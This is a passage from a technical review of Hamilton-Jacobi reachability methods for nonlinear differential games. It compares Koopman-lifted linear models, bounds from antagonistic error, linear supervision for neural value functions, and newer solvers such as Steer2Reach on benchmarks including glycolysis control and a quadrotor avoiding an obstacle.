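with a disturbance added and a lifted model of 15 variables fitted to data. With the disturbance acting only through the control channel, the overlap after about two seconds was 0.76 for the lifted model and 0.30 for the Taylor model. With the disturbance acting on both variables, which makes the Hamiltonian nonconvex, the figures were 0.58 and 0.30. In that game the Taylor model was slightly better for the first second, for example 0.85 against 0.80 at 0.66 seconds, so lifting paid off only at longer horizons.

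### Controlling a model of glycolysis

The largest test used a ten-variable model of glycolysis, the process by which cells break down glucose. The controller had to bring ATP, which supplies cells with energy, to a target concentration. It could change the glucose outside the cell and the total amounts of two pairs of molecules, NAD⁺/NADH and ATP/ADP. A bounded random disturbance acted on the same three quantities.

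Sharpless and colleagues compared their controller with two forms of model predictive control, which both used the same linear model and planned ten 0.1-second steps ahead. The game-based version alternated between improving the control against a fixed disturbance and improving the disturbance against that control. The stochastic version sampled 20 disturbance sequences and minimized the average cost. In each of 50 runs, all controllers faced the same random starting concentrations and the same disturbance, and the simulation used the true nonlinear equations.

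| Controller | Runs that reached the target | Average peak ATP | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman-Hopf | 96% | 3.06 | 0.81 s |
| Game-based predictive control | 22% | 2.14 | 0.02 s |
| Stochastic predictive control | 16% | 1.96 | 0.36 s |
| No control | 20% | 2.07 | – |

The predictive controllers did about as well as no control. They raised the total ATP/ADP pool, which was counterproductive in this network. The Koopman-Hopf controller instead amplified ATP's natural oscillations until a peak reached the target.

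But this test provides little evidence about lifting, because the model was an ordinary linear fit to the ten original variables, with no extra ones. The difference therefore came from the controllers, possibly because the Koopman-Hopf controller chose its own horizon while the other two always planned one second ahead. The disturbance was also random, so a 96% success rate does not show how the controller would do against the worst-case disturbance.

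Sharpless and colleagues state that all the reachable sets in the 2023 paper are approximate. The sets can include losing states and leave out winning ones because nothing limits the fitted model's error.

### Restoring the guarantee

*State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) adds antagonistic error to the lifted model. In the slow-manifold example, the linear model's equation for y lacks the term 2x₁(u₁ + d₁). With the input limits above, this term is at most 1.5|x₁| in magnitude, so it is bounded on the feasible tube.

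The difficulty is that trajectories of the linear model leave the surface of true lifted states. Projecting them back onto the surface would be a nonlinear operation, and the Hopf formula would no longer apply. Sharpless and colleagues let the trajectories leave, and prove the guarantee by comparing the values of four games:

- **The original game.** It has the nonlinear dynamics and the original target.
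- **The exact lifted game.** The extra variables follow their true nonlinear equations, and the target contains every lifted point whose original coordinates are in the original target. The extra variables only record functions of the state, so the value at Ψ(x) equals the original value at x.
- **The exact lifted game with a bounded target.** The full lifted target is infinitely long, but the error bound needs a bounded one. On the surface, the bounded target must lie inside the full one in a reach game and contain it in an avoid game. Its shape elsewhere does not matter, because exact trajectories that start on the surface never leave it.
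- **The linear game with antagonistic error.** It has the same bounded target, and its value can be found with the Hopf formula under the usual conditions.

Each change either preserves the value or makes it more conservative. For an avoid game, the last comparison works as it did without lifting. The error player can add the exact difference between the true lifted dynamics and the linear model, which keeps the state on the surface, so the error bound only has to hold on the part of the surface above the feasible tube. Other choices of error can take the state off the surface, but they only give the control's opponents more options.

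For reach games, the earlier proof shortens the error outside the tube. In a lifted game, the shortened error can push the state off the surface, where the bound may not hold. One remedy is to take the largest error over every state the system can reach from the starting state, so the error never needs shortening.

Reach games have a further problem, which is that the Hamiltonian may not be convex. A lifted model usually has more variables than controls, so the error player may be able to push in a direction in which the control cannot. The Hamiltonian is then not convex, as in the car example. This happens in the slow-manifold game, where the control has no effect on y in the linear model. The theorem still applies to the exact value of the linear game, but the Hopf formula may return a lower value, which is safe only in avoid games.

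### Sets that need not be convex

In an ordinary linear game with a convex target, the reachable set is always convex, so it cannot match a strongly curved true set. The reachable set of a lifted linear game is also convex, but only its points on the surface correspond to real states, and those states can form a nonconvex set. For example, x₂ ≤ y defines a convex half of the lifted space, but on the surface y = x₁² it becomes x₂ ≤ x₁², the nonconvex region below a parabola.

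Sharpless and colleagues demonstrated the method on the slow-manifold reach game and on an avoid game with the Van der Pol oscillator. Both systems have only two original state variables, so they could compute the true sets on a grid for comparison. The computed reach sets lay inside the true ones, and the computed avoid sets contained the true one. In both cases they estimated the largest error from a grid of sample points, which does not give a strict bound.

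For the Van der Pol oscillator, Sharpless and colleagues tried polynomials of degree three and four, with 10 and 15 lifted variables, and sets of five and nine bump-shaped functions, with 7 and 11 lifted variables. The largest lifts did not give the tightest sets. More variables reduced the average error in the original variables but not the maximum error, on which the guarantee depends. They suggest fitting the model to minimize the largest error instead of the sum of squares. A designer can also intersect the avoid sets from different lifts, as with several linear models.

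### Koopman eigenfunctions and other guarantees

A lift can also replace the original variables instead of adding to them. A Koopman eigenfunction is a function φ of the state that satisfies dφ/dt = λφ when no input acts, for a constant λ. The slow-manifold system has two that together determine the state:

φ₁ = x₁, with λ = a,
φ₂ = x₂ − c x₁², with λ = b and c = b/(b − 2a).

In these coordinates the system without inputs is exactly linear and still has only two variables. A control on x₁ again makes the system nonlinear, because it adds −2c x₁u to the rate of change of φ₂.

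Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary*, handle this term in two ways. The simpler one replaces each input's effect with its average over a region, which gives an approximation. The other looks for constant lower and upper limits on each input's strength throughout the region. A game with the weakest control and the strongest disturbance then gives a set inside the true reach set, and a game with the strongest control and the weakest disturbance gives a set that contains it.

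This proof assumes that the eigenfunctions are exact and that the limits hold wherever the game is played. The eigenfunctions are guaranteed to exist only near an equilibrium whose linearization has no eigenvalue with zero real part. Sutavani and Vaidya do not prove that the averaging error vanishes as they add eigenfunctions. They also treat the result of the Hopf search as a numerical approximation unless someone certifies it as the global optimum.

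The inner set can be very small. If a single control pushes in different directions at different states, as in the slow-manifold example, the only push available at every state is zero, so the control has no effect in the inner game. Sutavani and Vaidya tested their bounds on a two-variable system in which each input keeps a fixed direction in the new coordinates and only its strength varies, by a factor of up to three. The grid solution lay between the two sets, as predicted.

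They also estimated reach sets for robot arms with four and six state variables, using approximate eigenfunctions and averaged inputs. For the four-variable arm, the estimate was larger than the grid solution, which is the unsafe kind of error in a reach game. For the six-variable arm, they had no solution to compare with because the grid solver ran out of memory.

Other researchers obtain guarantees by propagating sets through a lifted model instead of solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. In *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, Naderi Akhormeh, Hafez and colleagues (2026) propagate zonotopes, which are polytopes that a computer can store and transform efficiently, and project the results back to the original variables. They assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, which means the dynamics change at a limited rate from one state to another.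 This limit makes it possible to bound a model's error between measured points. The resulting sets are meant to contain every state the system can reach, but like the feasible tube, they do not show which player can force an outcome.

*Koopman-inspired Implicit Backward Reachable Sets for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2023) applies lifting to the backward problem. It uses a Koopman over-approximation, which is a lifted linear model with a bounded error set large enough to cover every true step. The error set has the same role as antagonistic error, and the method can build a backward reachable set one step at a time in the lifted space.

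## Can linear solutions train better neural value functions?

Linear envelopes and lifted models are only as accurate as the linear model behind them. A neural network can learn from the true nonlinear dynamics instead, but its training becomes unreliable as the number of variables grows. *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games* (Sharpless, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by training a network partly to match the solution of a linear game.

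The network approximates the value function, taking a state and a time and returning a number. The method does not verify neural controllers trained in other ways.

### Learning from the equation alone

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network without giving it any correct values except those at the final time T. For a backward reachable tube, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation becomes

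min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V, t), J(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = J(x).

The term J(x) − V keeps the value from exceeding J, because a tube also includes states that are in the target now. Each training step draws random states and times, differentiates the network at those points, and adjusts the weights to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. Another term in the loss compares the network with J at time T. Without it, a constant function could satisfy the equation.

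The gradients have to be accurate because both the equation and the controller depend on them. Bansal and Tomlin therefore built the network from sine functions. The error was about ten times as large with three other functions that are more commonly used. They also trained the network near time T first and then slowly extended the range to earlier times.

In a pursuit game with three variables, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume after 16 hours of training. Training on the same game in six variables, with separate coordinates for each vehicle, took 17 hours and gave nearly the same accuracy. Training on a nine-variable game with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours, and the network found states from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Solving the game for each pair of vehicles misses these states, for the same reason that separate values can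 mislead an evader facing five pursuers.

Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make it hard to give any guarantee, and they do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. A network can have a low loss and still be far from the true value. For example, the zigzag functions from the first section satisfy their equation everywhere except at the creases, which random points almost never hit.

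Uniformly sampled points also become less informative in high dimensions because they can miss the region that matters. For example, a ball that touches every side of a box fills 0.25% of its volume in ten dimensions, but less than 10⁻²⁷ of its volume in 50.

### How far apart are the two values?

Sharpless and colleagues first bound the difference between the true value V and the value V_ℓ of the linear game. They add a player who controls the model error, as in a linear envelope, and solve the game twice. The error player opposes the control in one game, with value V⁺, and helps it in the other, with value V⁻. For a reach game, both V and V_ℓ lie between these values, so

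|V − V_ℓ| ≤ V⁺ − V⁻.

In the earlier example, dx/dt = 0.2 sin x + u + d, the linear model omits the sine. At x = 0.7 with one second left, the linear value is −0.05 and the true value is about 0.05. An error player with a limit of 0.2 can raise the linear value to 0.15 or lower it to −0.25. The bound is therefore 0.4, about four times the actual difference.

For a tube, Sharpless and colleagues limit the theorem, in a revised version of the paper, to states where the best disturbance strategy does not depend on the arrival time. This restriction is needed because the Hopf formula treats each arrival time as a separate game, and V_ℓ is the lowest of the resulting values. In the real game, the disturbance, like the evader earlier, must use one strategy against every arrival time, so the true value can be lower.

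Computing the bound with the Hopf formula also requires the usual convexity conditions, but the training does not use the bound. It helps justify imitating the linear solution, particularly near the point of linearization, where the bound shrinks to zero.

### Two training schemes

Both schemes start with a separate network for V_ℓ. This network can train on values from the Hopf formula, which made the earlier methods possible, or learn from the linear game's equation alone. For the 50-variable benchmark, training it took five minutes with Hopf values and ten without, and Sharpless and colleagues found no difference in the final accuracy.

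The main network V_θ then has two losses. The equation loss measures how far it is from satisfying the nonlinear equation. The linear loss measures how far it is from the linear solution:

L_linear = ρ ‖V_θ − V_ℓ‖ + ρ_g ‖∇V_θ − ∇V_ℓ‖,

where ρ and ρ_g are weights that the designer chooses. The simpler scheme, which Sharpless and colleagues call decayed, minimizes

(1 − λ) L_linear + λ L_equation,

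with λ starting at zero and rising during training. The network first copies the linear solution and then corrects it. Copying known values is much easier than solving a differential equation, and for wide, smooth networks there are guarantees of fast convergence. They do not cover the correction, which could get stuck on the way to the nonlinear solution. Because the network starts with approximate values for all times, it does not need DeepReach's gradual extension from the final time.

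While λ is between zero and one, the two losses conflict, because the linear solution does not satisfy the nonlinear equation. The augmented scheme avoids this by making λ an extra state variable:

dx/dt = (1 − λ) ℓ(x, u, d, t) + λ f(x, u, d, t),
dλ/dt = 0.

Neither player can change λ, so each λ defines a separate game. The game is linear at λ = 0 and is the original one at λ = 1. In the one-variable example, the dynamics become 0.2λ sin x + u + d. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the game's value at x = 0.7 rises from −0.05 to 0.05, crossing zero near λ = 0.5.

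The linear loss now applies only at λ = 0, where V_ℓ is correct, while the equation loss applies at every λ. Because the value changes continuously with λ, the linear solution serves as a boundary condition for learning the nonlinear one. The method needs an additional input variable and still extends the time range gradually.

### A game with 50 variables

To measure accuracy in 50 dimensions, Sharpless and colleagues needed a game with a known solution. In their benchmark, a "publisher" x₀ influences 49 "subscribers" xᵢ:

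dx₀/dt = a x₀ + α x₀² sin x₀,
dxᵢ/dt = −x₀ + a xᵢ + b uᵢ + c dᵢ − β x₀ xᵢ².

The control tries to make the sum of ½(x₀² + xᵢ² − r²) over all subscribers small, and the disturbance tries to make it large. Neither can affect the publisher, and the subscribers do not influence one another. The game therefore splits into 49 games with two variables each, and its value is their sum:

V(x, t) = V₁(x₀, x₁, t) + … + V₄₉(x₀, x₄₉, t).

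A grid can solve each of these games accurately. The games are identical, so one two-variable calculation gives the true value at any point in 50 dimensions. The proof covers the cost at a fixed final time. For a tube, the sum can be too low, because different subscribers may reach their lowest costs at different times.

Sharpless and colleagues trained the networks on the full 50-variable system, for four choices of α and β, and compared them with a baseline that used only the equation loss. They scored the reachable sets by overlap with the true set, as in the tests of lifted models. On average, the augmented scheme scored 2.4 times as high as the baseline, reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 23.7 and took 1.1 times as long. The decayed scheme scored 2.2 times as high as the baseline, reduced the error by a factor of 3.5 and was nearly 20 times faster.

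The overlap score cannot exceed 1, so the baseline's average was at most about 0.42. The baseline still missed most of the solution after 300,000 training steps with 60,000 points each. The decayed scheme used 10,000 steps with 10,000 points each, or 180 times fewer points in total. The speed-up comes from this shorter training and already includes the time for preparing the linear solution.

The training did not exploit the way the game splits up, so the comparison between the schemes is fair. But the result is weak evidence about 50-variable games in general, because the network only had to learn a sum of 49 copies of one two-variable function. If all 50 variables influenced one another, the value function could be far more complicated, and there would be no grid solution to check it against.

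### A drone avoiding an obstacle

The other test used a ten-variable quadrotor flying towards a cylindrical obstacle. Sharpless and colleagues had no exact solution for it, so they simulated the learned controllers from random states. A false positive is a state that the network classifies as safe but from which its controller crashes. A false negative is the opposite error. The recovered volume is the share of the state space that still counts as safe after a statistical correction.

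| Training method | Recovered volume | False positives | False negatives | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation loss only | 81.09% | 1.864% | 0.005% | 2.5 h |
| Decayed | 94.89% | 0.725% | 0.049% | 0.5 h |
| Decayed, adaptive weights | 94.96% | 0.234% | 0.326% | 0.8 h |
| Augmented | 88.92% | 0.908% | 0.041% | 4.5 h |

The adaptive version uses the gradients of the two losses to adjust the weight of the linear loss during training. It had the fewest false positives, which are the dangerous errors, and the most false negatives. For the other methods, false positives were much more common than false negatives. Sharpless and colleagues suspect this is because most random states in a high-dimensional space are safe, which biases the network towards safe values.

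The augmented scheme did worse than the decayed one here, although it had been more accurate in the benchmark. Sharpless and colleagues suggest that the quadrotor's solution is "not particularly nonlinear", so correcting the linear solution is easy and the extra variable only complicates the task. They recommend the augmented scheme for strongly nonlinear problems and the decayed one otherwise.

The equations partly support this explanation. They are linear except for two terms, g tan θ and g tan φ, which convert the drone's tilt into horizontal acceleration. At a tilt of half a radian, the tangent is only 9% larger than its linear approximation. But the training range extends to 1.5 radians, where the tangent is more than nine times as large as the approximation. So the dynamics are far from linear at the edge of the range, though this may have little effect on the set of safe states.

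The value also depends on only eight of the problem's ten variables, because the obstacle has no top or bottom, and height and vertical speed do not affect the horizontal motion. There is no disturbance, so this is an ordinary control problem and not a game.

Sharpless and colleagues trained the quadrotor's linear solution with the equation loss alone. The results are therefore evidence for learning from a linear solution, but not for using the Hopf formula to produce it. The settings they chose for the decayed scheme, after a search, stopped λ at 0.6, so the linear loss kept 40% of the weight before scaling by ρ = 0.1 and ρ_g = 0.2. The final network is a compromise between the linear and nonlinear solutions. This does little harm when the two are similar, but on a more nonlinear problem it could keep the network from learning the correct solution.

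### What a 99.9% guarantee means

The statistical correction uses conformal prediction, which turns test results into a guarantee about new cases. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal adapted it to neural reachable tubes in 2023. The designer simulates the learned controller from many random states and records the network's value at each state from which the controller fails. Normally a state counts as safe if its value is above zero. The correction raises this threshold until it excludes enough of the failures.

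Sharpless and colleagues can then say, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, that the learned controller keeps the quadrotor safe for 99.9% of the starting states above the threshold. A network that assigns high values to unsafe states needs a high threshold, which also excludes many safe states. This is why the baseline's recovered volume is only 81%.

The confidence level accounts for the chance that the random samples are unrepresentative, and increasing it takes few extra samples. If a controller fails from more than 0.1% of the states in a fixed set, the probability that it passes 37,000 independent random tests without a failure is less than 10⁻¹⁶.

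The remaining 0.1% of states is the more important limitation. They could lie anywhere in the set, for example all at high speed just in front of the obstacle. The percentage is for states drawn uniformly from the set, but a drone does not visit states uniformly. If it often passes through the states where failures occur, it can crash much more than once in a thousand flights. A proof, such as the one for linear envelopes, covers every state in the set if its conditions hold.

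Safety is also harder to test in games. In the quadrotor problem, which has no opponent, one simulation is enough to show whether the controller is safe from a given state. In a game, the simulation also needs a disturbance. If the disturbance comes from the same network as the controller, it may be weaker than the worst possible one, and the controller may pass tests that it should fail.

The statistical check has the advantage of working for any network, however inaccurate, and of testing the controller on the nonlinear equations. If the network is bad, the safe set is small, but the guarantee still holds.

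### Do newer solvers need linear solutions?

MPC-guided DeepReach gets its approximate values from model predictive control instead. It simulates many plans with the nonlinear dynamics and trains the network to fit the results while also minimizing the equation loss. These values guide training as a linear solution would, but they do not require a linear model. A final training stage reduces false positives.

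Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use no approximate values. Their solver, Steer2Reach, changes only the points at which the network has to satisfy the equation. It simulates trajectories with the best control and disturbance according to the current network, adds a little random noise, and trains on the states along these trajectories. As the network improves, the trajectories concentrate on states that matter in the game.

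Park and Tu compared the two solvers with a network that used only the equation loss at uniformly random points. They scored the overlap between the states that each network classified as safe and those from which its controller was safe in simulation:

| Problem | Variables | Equation loss only | MPC-guided DeepReach | Steer2Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
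| Pursuit | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Model racing car | 7 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last problem is a 40-variable version of the benchmark by Sharpless and colleagues. With the equation loss alone, the network identified no safe states correctly. Steer2Reach nearly solved the problem in 51 minutes, compared with 83 for the MPC-guided solver. Its advantage is clearer against the true value function, where its relative error was 0.10, while the MPC-guided solver's was 0.57 and the equation loss alone gave 1.77. This comparison is also more reliable because it does not depend on the strength of a learned opponent.

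Steer2Reach did poorly on the model racing car. The car's equations divide some terms by its speed and others by the square of its speed, so small simulation errors grow quickly. The simulated trajectories then drift from the real ones, and the network trains on the wrong states. Park and Tu tried to keep the trajectories within the allowed range, but this distorted the sample in other ways. The MPC-guided solver tolerates inaccurate simulations better because it uses them mainly to estimate values.

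Park and Tu also ran the publisher-subscriber game with up to 500 variables, and Steer2Reach's error grew much more slowly than the error with the equation loss alone. This game still splits into identical two-variable games, however many subscribers it has.

These results show that a network can learn the publisher-subscriber game without a linear solution if it has better training points or approximate values from another source. Park and Tu did not test linear supervision, so the results do not show which approach is best. Linear supervision may still require the least computation when a good linear model is available, since the decayed scheme needs neither simulated trajectories nor repeated planning.

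Other solvers use reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves through trial and error. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) considers random disturbances instead of worst-case ones. It trains on sampled trajectories, with a reward defined so that the learned value equals the probability of reaching a target before entering a forbidden set. This probability does not guarantee success against every disturbance.

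### Later work by Sharpless and Herbert

Sharpless and Herbert's later papers on value functions deal with more complicated tasks rather than linear approximations. In 2025, they worked with Dylan Hirsch, Sander Tonkens and Nikhil Shinde on reinforcement learning with two objectives. In a 2026 paper with Hirsch, Oswin So and Chuchu Fan, they break down the value function of a task that uses logical rules to combine several goals and safety requirements.

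They extended this approach to games in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026), which applies it to drug dosing. They build the value for two objectives from the values of simpler games. For example, a controller that has to reach two targets can aim for a state in one target from which it can still reach the other. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), which they also co-wrote, develops the underlying theory of viscosity solutions for a wider range of tasks. Such decompositions simplify the task but not the dynamics, so each simpler game still needs a solver that can handle all the state variables.
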